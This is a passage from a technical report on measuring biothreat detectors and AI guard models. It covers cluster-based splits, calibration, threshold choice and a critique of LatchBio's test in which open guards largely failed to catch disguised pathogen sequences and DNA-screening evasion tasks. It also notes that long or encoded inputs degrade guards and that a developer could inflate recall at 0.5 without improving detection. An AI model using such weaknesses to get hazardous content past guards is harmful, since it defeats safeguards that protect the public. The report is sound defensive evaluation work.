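Khan then clustered all 854 proteins with CD-HIT at 40% identity, which gave 597 clusters. Some clusters contained both toxins and benign proteins, so Khan labeled each cluster by its majority class when balancing the split. Khan assigned 477 clusters (708 proteins) to training and 120 clusters (146 proteins) to the test. The random split had 683 training proteins and 171 test proteins.

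The three detectors are simple statistical models that run on an ordinary computer. They use each protein's amino-acid composition and general properties such as its length, weight and electric charge.

| Detector | AUC, random split | AUC, grouped split | Recall at 1% false alarms, random split | Recall at 1% false alarms, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.953 | 0.919 | 26.7% | 12.1% |
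| Logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.871 | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.898 | 0.865 | 15.1% | 8.3% |

AUC fell by only about 3 points in each case (Khan's text gives 4 to 8, which doesn't match the published figures), but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about half. A developer who looked only at AUC would conclude that the relatives had made little difference and miss the drop in recall, which matters to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. The random forest's false-alarm rate at 95% recall also rose, from 35.3% to 51.2%.

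The direction of these results is plausible, but the size of the drop in recall is very uncertain. If about half of the 146 test proteins are benign, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 1.4%. Recall at "1%" is then roughly the share of toxins that score at least as high as the highest-scoring benign protein, so one unusual benign protein could account for much of the drop. The published 95% intervals for the random forest, 20.0–84.4% and 6.7–29.6%, overlap, and they are probably too narrow because Khan resampled individual proteins instead of clusters.

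The two splits also have different test proteins, and Khan used only one version of each, so some of the gap could come from difficult clusters landing in the grouped test set by chance. Repeating the grouped split 20 times with different random assignments would show how much the result varies.

In other datasets the gap could be larger. With 854 proteins in 597 clusters, at least 340 of the proteins must be alone in their clusters. These have no close relatives in the dataset for a random split to separate them from. In a collection dominated by a few large toxin families, a random split could put many more relatives on opposite sides.

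One of Khan's additional checks is hard to reconcile with the main results. Detectors that used only amino-acid composition had an AUC of about 0.50–0.55, barely better than chance, and Khan concludes that the full detectors rely on the order of the amino acids. But nearly all the features in the full detectors depend only on composition and length. The main exception is an index of how unstable the protein is likely to be. This index seems unlikely to raise AUC from 0.55 to 0.95, so one of the experiments may contain an error.

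Khan published each protein's database identifier, label, cluster and split, so other researchers can download the sequences from public databases and rerun everything to check it. Khan therefore didn't have to distribute a file of toxin sequences. Other benchmarks could publish their clusters in the same way.

### Choosing a similarity cut-off

Clustering at a cut-off of 40% identity doesn't guarantee that every training protein is below 40% identity with every test protein. CD-HIT compares each new sequence with only one representative per cluster, so two proteins in different clusters can still be more similar to each other than the cut-off allows. Step 5 includes a second search for this reason.

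Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared test proteins directly with training sequences. They wanted to test models that learn patterns from protein sequences, using proteins absent from the nearly 50 million training sequences. They chose the test proteins first, then removed every training sequence with at least 80% identity to one of them, provided that the match covered at least 80% of both sequences.

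This rule misses fragments, because a short training sequence that perfectly matches part of a long test protein covers only a small share of that protein. Maiwald and colleagues therefore ran another search for the viral test proteins, in which a match had to cover 80% of either sequence. This search removed a further 9,766 training sequences.

An 80% cut-off removes near-copies but leaves many related sequences. That suited the study because the unfiltered models were supposed to learn from viral proteins in general. The same cut-off would be much too loose to support a claim about unfamiliar protein families.

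Maiwald and colleagues used a different rule to remove all viral proteins from training. They removed the 434,907 sequences that the database classed as viral and every other sequence with at least 30% identity to a viral protein, for a total of 2,363,337. More than four-fifths of these had no viral label, so a tester who separated proteins by taxonomy alone would leave them in the training data.

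A screener's test set can also overlap with the training data of the model it is built on. Maiwald and colleagues couldn't tell whether ESM-2, a widely used protein model, had been trained on their test proteins, because its developers haven't published which sequences they used. The same uncertainty applies to any screener built on ESM-2. This overlap is less serious than overlap in labelled data, since ESM-2 wasn't trained on threat labels, but it may still make proteins from ESM-2's training data easier to classify.

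### Choosing the group

The choice of group determines which question the recall figure answers.

| Items kept together | What the test then measures |
|---|---|
| A document and its rewritten versions | Recall on new documents from the same collection |
| All items from one paper, database or website | Recall on material from a new source |
| All prompts from one template | Recall on new phrasings |
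| All prompts by one author | Recall on requests that other people write |
| All proteins in one family | Recall on unfamiliar kinds of protein |

A shared author is easy to overlook as a shared source. Experts have habits, such as a favourite organism or a typical way of describing a laboratory problem, and a detector can learn them. If a developer trained a guard on half of BioTIER's threat prompts and tested it on the other half, the same 15 specialists would have written both halves. Splitting the prompts by author would only partly help, because the specialists also reviewed each other's prompts.

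Some relations can't be removed without changing the task. A screener that searches a list of known toxins is supposed to have those toxins on its list. If a tester deletes a family from the list and then tests the screener on that family, recall will almost certainly be low. The test still helps estimate how the screener would handle a toxin that nobody has listed, but not how it handles ordinary orders for known toxins.

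The most relevant split therefore depends on the provider's concerns and is not always the strictest. A DNA provider concerned mainly with orders for known, regulated sequences needs to measure recall on those sequences and their close variants. A provider concerned about AI-designed proteins needs a test on unfamiliar families, and *CRC-Screen* also holds out whole families. Most providers have both concerns, so a benchmark should report recall for both cases. If the two figures differ greatly, the detector depends heavily on having seen related threats.

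Clusters should also be kept whole when the data is split for calibration. Khan calibrated the detectors' scores with five-fold cross-validation inside the training data, but doesn't mention keeping clusters whole within the folds. If related sequences were in different folds, the detectors would have seemed more accurate during calibration than they are on new families, and their scores would be overconfident.

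### A source-overlap table

A benchmark result should come with a table of every known link between the detector's training data and the benchmark. Each row covers one relation and gives the check, the number of items removed, and recall with and without the affected items. For BioSafe-Guard, the published information would fill the table like this:

| Training source | Benchmark source | Relation | Check | Threats removed | Recall on all threats | Recall without the relation |
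|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Swiss-Prot toxins | 631 Swiss-Prot toxins | Same database | No shared entries | Not stated | 98.9% | Not measured |
| 300 Swiss-Prot toxins | 631 Swiss-Prot toxins | Possibly related proteins | None described | None reported | 98.9% | Not measured |
| One prompt template | Mainly one template | Probably the same template | 50 prompts reworded in four ways | None | 98.9% | 80–96% |
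| Biomedical papers read by the base model | Proteins described in the literature | Possibly the same proteins | None described | None reported | 98.9% | Not measured |

Removing the affected items isn't always possible. In the first row, every threat in the benchmark comes from Swiss-Prot, so removing the affected ones would leave nothing to test. In such cases, the last column has to come from new items, as it does for the template.

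When a relation affects only some of the threats, it is simple to calculate recall separately for those threats and the rest. In the invented benchmark, the detector flags 186 of 200 threats at a threshold of 0.05. If 60 of the threats come from papers that also supplied training data, and the detector flags 59 of them, then it flags 127 of the other 140. Recall is 93.0% on all the threats, 98.3% on the affected ones and 90.7% on the rest.

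The 7.6-point difference isn't necessarily due to the shared papers, because threats from well-known papers may be easier to recognise. As with reworded prompts, a control detector that never trained on those papers would help separate the two explanations.

Benign items need their own rows, with false-alarm rates instead of recall. BioSafe-Guard's 300 benign test prompts came from the same database and prompt-writing process as its toxin prompts, so its false-alarm rate may be higher than the reported 1.0% on other kinds of harmless request. A developer who trains on one database of harmless proteins and tests on another might well find more false alarms.

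## Why recall at 0.5 depends on calibration

Recall depends on the threshold even when the labels are correct and the benchmark doesn't overlap with the training data. The invented detector from the first section flags 60% of threats at a threshold of 0.5 and 93% at 0.05. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, describes 0.5 as the usual threshold for guards and argues that it is often a poor one.

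The number comes from the way many guards work. The guard is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a prompt is dangerous. It gives each possible answer a number called a logit, written here as z_yes and z_no, and the score is

score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The score is above 0.5 exactly when "yes" has the higher logit, so 0.5 is the point at which the model's answer changes. A guard that prints only "safe" or "unsafe" normally has the same cut-off built in, which is why *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard for Taiwan, describes such guards as having a fixed decision threshold. Whether an operator should start blocking at 0.5 depends on how common threats are and how much harm each kind of error does.

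### When 0.5 is the right cut-off

Take an item that has a probability p of being a threat. If the operator flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA, where c_FA is the cost of a false alarm. If the operator lets it through, the expected cost is p × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging is at least as cheap when p × c_miss ≥ (1 − p) × c_FA, which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

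If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right-hand side is 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then minimises expected loss if the score is the true probability of a threat in the traffic being screened.

For biothreats, it is hard to defend treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. Nobody knows the true ratio, but every threshold implies one. *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, Mistral's documentation for its small guard model, suggests lowering the default threshold of 0.5 to 0.3 for a stricter policy. For calibrated scores, 0.3 is right when a miss is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may suit rude comments on a forum, but it seems too low for help with a pathogen.

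### How prevalence moves every score

The other condition, that the score is the true probability, can fail even for a detector that was perfectly calibrated when its developers tested it. The reason is easiest to see in odds, which are p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule,

odds that an item is a threat = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio compares how often an item like this one turns up among threats with how often it turns up among benign items. The prior odds are prevalence / (1 − prevalence). Taking natural logarithms gives

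log-odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds.

Changing the prevalence changes the prior odds but not any item's likelihood ratio, so it adds the same amount to every item's log-odds. The log prior odds are 0 in a balanced set and about −3 at a prevalence of 4.7%. An item with a score of 0.9 in the balanced set has odds of 9 to 1. At 4.7% prevalence, its odds are about 0.44 to 1, so its score should be 0.31.

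Detector A, the first of two invented detectors compared here, is calibrated for a balanced set. Its log-odds are normally distributed, with a mean of +2 for threats and −2 for benign items, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. A score of 0.5 is a log-odds of 0, which is one standard deviation below the threat mean and one above the benign mean. Detector A therefore has a recall of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% at this threshold.

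Detector B is the same model, calibrated for 4.7% prevalence, so every log-odds is 3 lower. The mean is now −1 for positives and −5 for negatives. At a threshold of 0.5, detector B has a recall of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

A benchmark that reports recall at 0.5 would make detector A look far better than detector B. Detector B's log-odds are detector A's minus 3, so the two rank every item identically and both have an AUC of 0.92. At a threshold of 0.047, which is a log-odds of −3, detector B flags exactly the items that detector A flags at 0.5.

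Detector B's low recall isn't a defect either. The next table shows how it would perform on 10,000 items, of which 470 (4.7%) are threats. Costs are relative to a false alarm, which has a cost of 1.

| Threshold for detector B | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 325 | 59 | 384 | 32,234 |
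| 0.047 | 84% | 16% | 75 | 1,512 | 1,587 | 8,937 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 42% | 17 | 4,001 | 4,018 | 5,684 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds, even though it misses most of the threats. If a miss is 99 times as bad, 0.01 is the best, as the rule predicts. Few operators would accept a false-alarm rate of 42%. Those who wouldn't must either think a miss is less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm or have a limit that the rule ignores, such as the number of items their reviewers can read.

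The greater harm of a miss can also offset low prevalence. Detector A's threshold of 0.5 is the right one at 4.7% prevalence if a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm (0.953 / 0.047). BioSafe-Guard was trained on equal numbers of toxin and benign prompts and refuses any prompt that scores above 0.5. If its scores are calibrated for that mix, 0.5 is the right threshold when 1 prompt in 1,000 is a threat and a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a defensible policy even if no one chose it.

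When threats are that rare, calibrated scores seldom reach 0.5. Recalibrated for a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the same invented detector would have a recall of 0.7% at a threshold of 0.5. To reach 84% recall at that threshold, a calibrated detector of this kind would need an AUC of about 0.9997. So if a detector has high recall at 0.5 in real traffic, either it separates threats from benign traffic extraordinarily well or its scores overstate the probability of a threat. Overstatement may be useful, since missed threats can be so harmful, but usually nobody has deliberately chosen how large it should be.

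All of this assumes that only the mix of harmful and benign items changes. If the benign items in a benchmark are harder than those in ordinary traffic, the likelihood ratios change too, and adding a constant to every log-odds will not correct the scores.

### How well published guards are calibrated

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a guard's decisions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the guard gives to the answer it chose. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct decisions, and then average the gaps:

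ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards were overconfident, making most of their decisions with 90–100% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its comparison but had less reliable confidence. It also counts wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence. For a biothreat detector, these include threats that score below 0.1, which the detector will miss unless the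 operator lowers the threshold below 0.1 too.

A guard's ECE can differ greatly between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that the first Llama-Guard has an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. WildGuard has an ECE of 33.8% on the moderation set and 6.3% on the HarmBench prompts. On a set of harmful requests, a guard looks very well calibrated if it tends to give high scores and badly calibrated if it tends to give low ones. Differences in what each benchmark counts as harmful probably contribute too. Calling a detector "calibrated" therefore means little without stating the prevalence of harmful items and the kind of items tested.

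A low ECE also does not imply high recall. A detector that gives every item a score of 0.047 is perfectly calibrated at 4.7% prevalence, but its recall at 0.5 is zero.

Tasawong and colleagues varied the threshold directly. They found that two fine-tuned guards, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, reached their highest F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, and they concluded that a fixed threshold of 0.5 may significantly understate how well such guards perform.

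Part of that result comes from F1 itself. F1 equals 2 × true positives / (flagged items + threats). Flagging one more item with probability p of being a threat adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. If scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. A calibrated guard with a maximum F1 of 0.8 should reach it at a threshold of 0.4.

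That explanation doesn't account for a peak near 0.1 unless the best F1 was only about 0.2, so the two guards' scores are probably too low for this benchmark. But two of the benchmark's three subsets are balanced, and a guard calibrated for traffic with few threats would show the same pattern. Changing the threshold had little effect on the third model, the general-purpose Gemma-3 27B, which flagged too much at most settings.

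### What else moves the scores

Because developers have fewer examples of threats than benign examples, they often give threats extra weight in training or copy them. If a model fits its training data well, giving threats w times the weight multiplies the odds by w, which adds ln(w) to every log-odds. A weight of 20 adds almost exactly 3, enough to turn detector B into detector A. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes adding reworded copies of each positive example because its method of generating examples produces more negatives than positives. Copying makes sense for training, but the resulting scores will tend to be too high for traffic in which threats are rare.

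Label smoothing replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.95 and 0.05, to discourage overconfidence. With those targets, an item with a true probability p gets a score of about 0.9p + 0.05. The score crosses 0.5 where p does, so decisions at 0.5 stay the same in principle. But a model that fits these targets gives no item a score below 0.05, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag everything.

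Taking the highest of several scores raises the result. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter flags a document if any chunk's score exceeds the threshold. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores each text separately for six kinds of harm and uses the highest score. If each chunk of a benign document has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the chunks are independent, a ten-chunk document has a 9.6% chance of being falsely flagged. Chunks of one document resemble each other, so the real increase is probably smaller, but long documents will still be falsely flagged more often than short ones at the same threshold.

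Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the guard's model card, suggests several quantised versions and mentions a trade-off between size and performance, but gives no figures for how the scores change. A small uniform change in scores can matter for a detector with many items near the threshold. Lowering all of detector B's log-odds by 0.2 would reduce its recall at 0.5 from 31% to 27%. A benchmark result should therefore come from the version that the operator will run.

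When a guard takes its policy as text, the wording of the policy can affect its scores. Shieldstral receives an instruction, which includes how strict to be, and a yes-or-no question about the content. Calvi and colleagues trained it with strict, moderate and lenient instructions so that the strictness would affect its answers. In an example from Mistral's documentation, one abusive message scores 0.007 when the question is about hate speech, 0.798 for threats and 0.998 for harassment. Those are three different policies, so the scores should differ. But a tester screening for biological threats also has to choose between a narrow question about weapons and a broad one about unsafe content, and recall at 0.5 may depend heavily on that choice.

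Changes to the training data can greatly change a model's results at a fixed threshold. Calvi and colleagues tested successive versions of Shieldstral on examples from a detailed taxonomy of harms.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data | 46.0% | 90.8% | About 8% |
| Public and generated data | 95.0% | 75.9% | About 50% |
| Merged with two other versions | 85.7% | 92.0% | About 13% |

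Recall more than doubled between the first two versions, but the false-alarm rate rose about sixfold. With only one operating point for each version, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better separation of positives from negatives and how much from a general rise in scores. The merged version is a clearer improvement on the second, because it removes about three-quarters of the false alarms while losing 9 points of recall.

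### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration adjusts a finished detector's scores to match the labels in a calibration split. Some methods can't change recall at 0.5 at all.

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by a positive number T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T.

A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so an item below 0.5 stays below it. With T = 2, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.40. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced one guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. This did not change any decision at 0.5. Decisions at other thresholds can change. With T = 2, a score of 0.005 becomes 0.066, which moves it above a threshold of 0.01.

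Platt scaling adds an offset:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

After Platt scaling, the new score is 0.5 where the old log-odds was −b/a, so a nonzero b moves the cut-off. With a = 1 and b = 3, Platt scaling converts detector B's scores into detector A's and raises B's recall at 0.5 from 31% to 84%. The ranking and the AUC don't change as long as a is positive.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a non-decreasing step function to the labels and replaces each score with the value of its step. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical detector from the first section has a calibration split with the same counts as the benchmark, grouped into three bands.

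| Original score | Threats | Benign items | New score at 20% prevalence | New score at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 14 | 784 | 0.018 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 66 | 12 | 0.846 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 and above | 120 | 4 | 0.968 | 0.107 |

The detector's recall at 0.5 is 60%. Recalibrating its scores to the split raises recall to 93%, because the middle band now scores above 0.5. Correcting them for a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 instead puts every band below 0.5, so recall falls to zero. Neither change affects what the detector has learned about biology. Better calibration can therefore raise or lower recall at 0.5, depending on the prevalence for which the developer calibrates.

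Isotonic regression needs more labelled items than Platt scaling because it fits a step function with many levels instead of two parameters. With only a few threats in the calibration split, the score at which the step function crosses 0.5 can depend on one or two of them.

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. The developer gives the guard an input with no content, measures how much it favours one answer, and subtracts that bias from all its scores. This offset can change decisions at 0.5. Contextual calibration worked well for classifying prompts, but temperature scaling was more useful for responses.

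None of these methods can separate items with the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before it answers and gives 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. The guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false-alarm rate was limited to 1%.

### The thresholds in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* applied a biological-content filter to real training data at two very different thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues chose the classifier's main threshold, 0.0105, because it removed about 5% of the annealing data, the higher-quality text used in the last stage of training. Another version of the filter used a threshold of 0.5, which removed 2.02%.

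The annealing data contained about 89 million documents, so the lower threshold removed about 4.4 million and the higher one about 1.8 million. The 2.6 million that only the lower threshold removed had a highest score between the two thresholds, and they made up about 31% of the documents that the blocklist had passed to the classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues chose their low threshold by the share of documents removed and say that they preferred to filter too much, so the published figures don't show that the classifier's scores were far too low. About 34% of the classifier's training documents were threats (67,517 of 198,184). If its scores were calibrated for that mix, a threshold of 0.0105 would be right when a miss is about 94 times as bad as a needless removal. Someone who mainly wants to avoid misses could reasonably weigh the two errors that way.

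The mix of documents in use also differed from the training mix. Llama labelled only 11.4% of a sample of flagged web documents as threats, so scores calibrated for the training mix would be too high for such documents. Taking the highest score over a document's chunks also tends to raise scores. Finding out whether the scores are too high or too low would require expert labels for a random sample of documents that scored between 0.0105 and 0.5. If 60% of those scoring around 0.1 were threats, for example, the scores would be too low.

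We can't calculate recall at either threshold from the removal shares, because the extra 2.6 million documents could be mostly threats or mostly harmless virology. We can't infer recall from the trained models' results either, because the model trained on data filtered at 0.5 isn't one of the 11 that O'Brien and colleagues tested in their main experiments.

### Shieldstral and ShieldGemma at 0.5

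When Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026, it compared the model with other guard models by F1. Shieldstral and ShieldGemma both produce scores, and Mistral applied a threshold of 0.5 to each. Zeng and colleagues had reported "optimal F1" for ShieldGemma, the F1 at whichever threshold gives the highest value. Two general safety benchmarks appear in both sources.

| Benchmark | Shieldstral 3B, F1 at 0.5 | ShieldGemma 9B, F1 at 0.5 | ShieldGemma 9B, optimal F1 |
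|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| ToxicChat | 84.1% | 62.4% | 69.4% |

On the OpenAI set, ShieldGemma is 2.8 points behind Shieldstral at 0.5 but slightly ahead with its best threshold. On ToxicChat, using the best threshold closes only about a third of the gap, so calibration doesn't fully explain Shieldstral's lead there. The last column favors ShieldGemma because Zeng and colleagues chose its best threshold using the test items, and Shieldstral's threshold wasn't tuned that way. The setups may also differ. For the OpenAI set, Zeng and colleagues used the benchmark's own definitions of harm and treated each text as a model's output.

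The largest gaps are on benchmarks for which Zeng and colleagues give no optimal F1. On HarmBench prompts, Mistral reports an F1 of 99.4% for Shieldstral and 50.2% for ShieldGemma. If every prompt in that set is harmful, there can be no false alarms, so recall = F1 / (2 − F1), which would be 98.8% for Shieldstral and 33.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma might do much better at a lower threshold, or its policies might not cover some of the requests. We can't tell which from a single figure at 0.5.

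The comparison by Zeng and colleagues at Google had the opposite bias. It used optimal F1 for guards that give a score and ordinary F1 for guards that give only a label, such as WildGuard. Part of ShieldGemma's lead over WildGuard may therefore come from having a threshold to optimise.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the score as calibrated. The F1 figures on the model card don't test that claim, because F1 at 0.5 depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls. None of these benchmarks is specifically about biology, but the next section covers an independent test of Shieldstral on biological material.

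### For and against a common 0.5

The best argument for testing every detector at a threshold of 0.5 is that many people will use that threshold. It is the default in Mistral's code for Shieldstral. According to Mozilla.ai's *ShieldGemma* documentation, a prompt passes by default if its score is below 0.5. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes the output as "Yes" or "No", and a user who takes the more likely word is also using 0.5. A small company that installs a detector probably has no labelled biothreats it could use to find a better threshold.

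A fixed threshold also prevents a tester from trying many thresholds on the benchmark and publishing the most flattering result. The optimal F1 figures for ShieldGemma show how much this can change a score, although differences in setup make the comparison inexact.

The argument against comparing detectors at 0.5 is that the same threshold can mean a different policy for each one. At 0.5, detector A has a false-alarm rate of 16% and detector B has one of 0.6%, so their recall is being compared at different sensitivity settings. On some scales the midpoint has no special status. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores risk from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies, or a threshold chosen on validation data.

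Fixing the threshold at 0.5 stops the tester from tuning it, but a developer who knows that buyers will compare recall at 0.5 can still raise it without improving the detector. The developer can copy more threats into the training data or add an offset to the scores. Publishing the false-alarm rate at 0.5 would expose this, provided that the benign items are hard enough.

Recall at 0.5 measures only the share of these threats that the detector would flag for someone who installs it and keeps its default settings. If a developer ships a different default threshold, the tester should use that instead. Testing the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 0.5, for example, would measure a setting that its developers replaced with 0.0105 in their main filter. To find out which of two detectors separates threats from benign items better, the tester has to compare them at the same false-alarm rate or across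 all thresholds.

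## Deciding whether another threshold would help, and choosing it before the test

A detector with low recall at 0.5 may only need a lower threshold, or it may be unable to separate threats from benign items. The AUC helps distinguish the two cases because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If the AUC is high, most threats score higher than most benign items, and a lower threshold can catch more threats. If the AUC is close to 0.5, lowering the threshold raises the false alarm rate about as fast as it raises recall, so no threshold will work well.

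The tester should look up recall at the highest false-alarm rate the operator would accept, because a high AUC alone doesn't show that another threshold would help. AUC averages recall over all false-alarm rates, including those no operator would accept. Suppose the limit is 2%. The invented detector from the first section reaches 93% recall within that limit, so the problem was its threshold of 0.5. Detector B, from the comparison of calibrated scores, has an AUC of 0.92, but its recall at 2% false alarms is only 48%, compared with 31% at a threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold helps a little, but catching most threats would take a better detector.

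### A test of six open guards

In August 2026, a few days after Mistral released Shieldstral, LatchBio published *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, which describes a guard that no threshold could make effective. LatchBio, a biology software company whose staff helped build BioSecBench-Refusal, tested six open guards on 33 of the benchmark's Red-Team tasks and 40 of its Routine tasks. The hidden hazards included disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to get around DNA screening.

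A guard can't open attachments, so LatchBio pasted the sequence files, tables and notes into the text. Each guard classified each item three times, and LatchBio used the majority result. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard accept a written policy, so LatchBio gave them one about biological weapons and dual-use pathogens and toxins. The other four guards used their built-in categories.

| Guard | Threats caught, of 33 | Routine tasks refused, of 40 | Balanced accuracy |
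|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 (76%) | 22 (55%) | 0.60 |
| WildGuard | About 11 (33%) | 11 (27.5%) | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 (24%) | 11 (27.5%) | 0.48 |
| Nemotron | 3 (9%) | 5 (12.5%) | 0.48 |
| Shieldstral at 0.5 | 0 | At most 5 | At most 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign items that the guard lets through. It equals the AUC calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts alone, so a guard that flags at random gets 0.5. The sixth guard, Qwen3Guard, refused 14 of the routine tasks.

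WildGuard's recall in the table is calculated from LatchBio's remark that WildGuard tied Shieldstral's best overall result of 40 correct items. LatchBio gives an overall accuracy of roughly 28% for Nemotron, but Nemotron caught 3 threats and accepted 35 routine tasks, which makes 38 correct out of 73, or 52%.

Shieldstral is the only one of the six for which LatchBio analysed a continuous score. The 33 threats had a mean score of 0.005, so their scores add up to about 0.17. None of them can have reached the default threshold of 0.5, so recall at that threshold was zero. The routine tasks had a mean score of 0.072, so at most five of them can have reached 0.5.

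The AUC of 0.41 makes it very unlikely that the zero recall came from a misplaced threshold, because a random threat outscored a random routine task only 41% of the time. With so few items, a rough 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.28 to 0.54. The test is therefore good evidence that Shieldstral can't usefully separate threats from routine tasks, but it doesn't establish that the guard ranks them backwards, as LatchBio argues. The difference between the mean scores is weaker evidence, since a few high-scoring routine tasks could produce it. The highest score went to a routine request for a *Salmonella* genome-engineering toolkit.

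Mistral calls Shieldstral's scores calibrated, but they averaged about 0.04 on a set where 45% of the items are threats. Recalibration wouldn't help, because Platt scaling on items like these would move nearly every score close to 0.45, and recall at a threshold of 0.5 would remain near zero.

LatchBio also claims that Shieldstral catches only 24% of threats even at its most aggressive threshold, and gets 0% of items right at its worst threshold. Neither claim can hold for all thresholds. At a threshold of zero, Shieldstral flags everything, so it catches all 33 threats and gets 33 of 73 items right. Getting every item wrong would require every routine task to score higher than every threat, which would make the AUC zero. The 24% is presumably the recall at the lowest threshold LatchBio tried. Shieldstral already refused more than half of the routine tasks at that threshold, so the mistake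 hardly changes the conclusion.

Llama Guard 4 had the highest recall, at 76%, but it also flagged 55% of the routine tasks. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 42 points. The categories it assigned are more worrying than the size of the gap. It assigned the indiscriminate weapons category, which covers biological weapons, 34 times on routine tasks and only 3 times on threats. When it flagged a threat, the category was usually code interpreter abuse, probably because the prompt contained a script or a sequence file. An operator who acted only on the weapons category would therefore have very low recall.

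The length of gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning raises a similar doubt. On threats, runs with the right verdict had a median of 343 words, against 141 for runs with the wrong one. On routine tasks the wrong runs were longer, with a median of 321 words against 202. LatchBio suggests that longer reasoning helps the guard find hidden threats but can also lead it to refuse harmless work. A simpler description is that in both cases the longer runs were the ones that ended in a flag. Length by itself is therefore poor evidence that the guard understood the hazard.

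Another threshold might still help some of the guards that returned only a label. Their weights are open, so a tester can often read the probability of the "unsafe" answer and calculate an AUC from it. Counting how many of the three runs flagged an item also gives a coarse score. If a guard flags a particular threat in 30% of runs, a majority vote catches it 22% of the time, while a rule that requires only one flag catches it 66% of the time. LatchBio used only the majority vote, which gives one operating point per guard.

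The sample is too small for precise figures. The 95% interval for recall runs from 59% to 87% for Llama Guard 4 and from 13% to 41% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

The items are also unusually hard for a text classifier, because Wintermute and colleagues wrote the Red-Team tasks for agents with analysis tools, and a guard has none. WildGuard sometimes responded to long stretches of nucleotides by repeating one line instead of giving a verdict. Mistral warns in the model card that encoded text and very long documents can make Shieldstral less reliable. It reports an F1 of 88.1% for Shieldstral on WildGuardTest, a general safety benchmark.

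A guard with an AUC of 0.41 on hidden hazards could therefore still have a much higher one on plainly worded requests about pathogens, which BioTIER would test better. LatchBio's result still matters to an operator whose users can paste in sequence data, because a guard that can't interpret the data will miss these hazards in deployment too.

The wording of the policy may have contributed to the result. LatchBio asked Shieldstral whether the content should be refused on biosecurity grounds, while Mistral's examples use questions about the content itself, such as whether it promotes violence. Unfamiliarity with the subject doesn't fully explain the result, since *Shieldstral* lists indiscriminate weapons among the guard's training categories. Trying several questions on a calibration split, and using only the best one on the test set, would show how much the wording matters.

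### Three rules for choosing a threshold

If the ranking is good enough, the tester can choose a threshold on the calibration split by setting a limit on false alarms, a recall target, or how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms.

Setting a threshold from a false-alarm budget requires only benign items. With 10,000 of them and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the 100th-highest score, and the false-alarm rate on new traffic of the same kind will very probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 300 benign items, the threshold is the third-highest score and the range is 0.2% to 2.4%.

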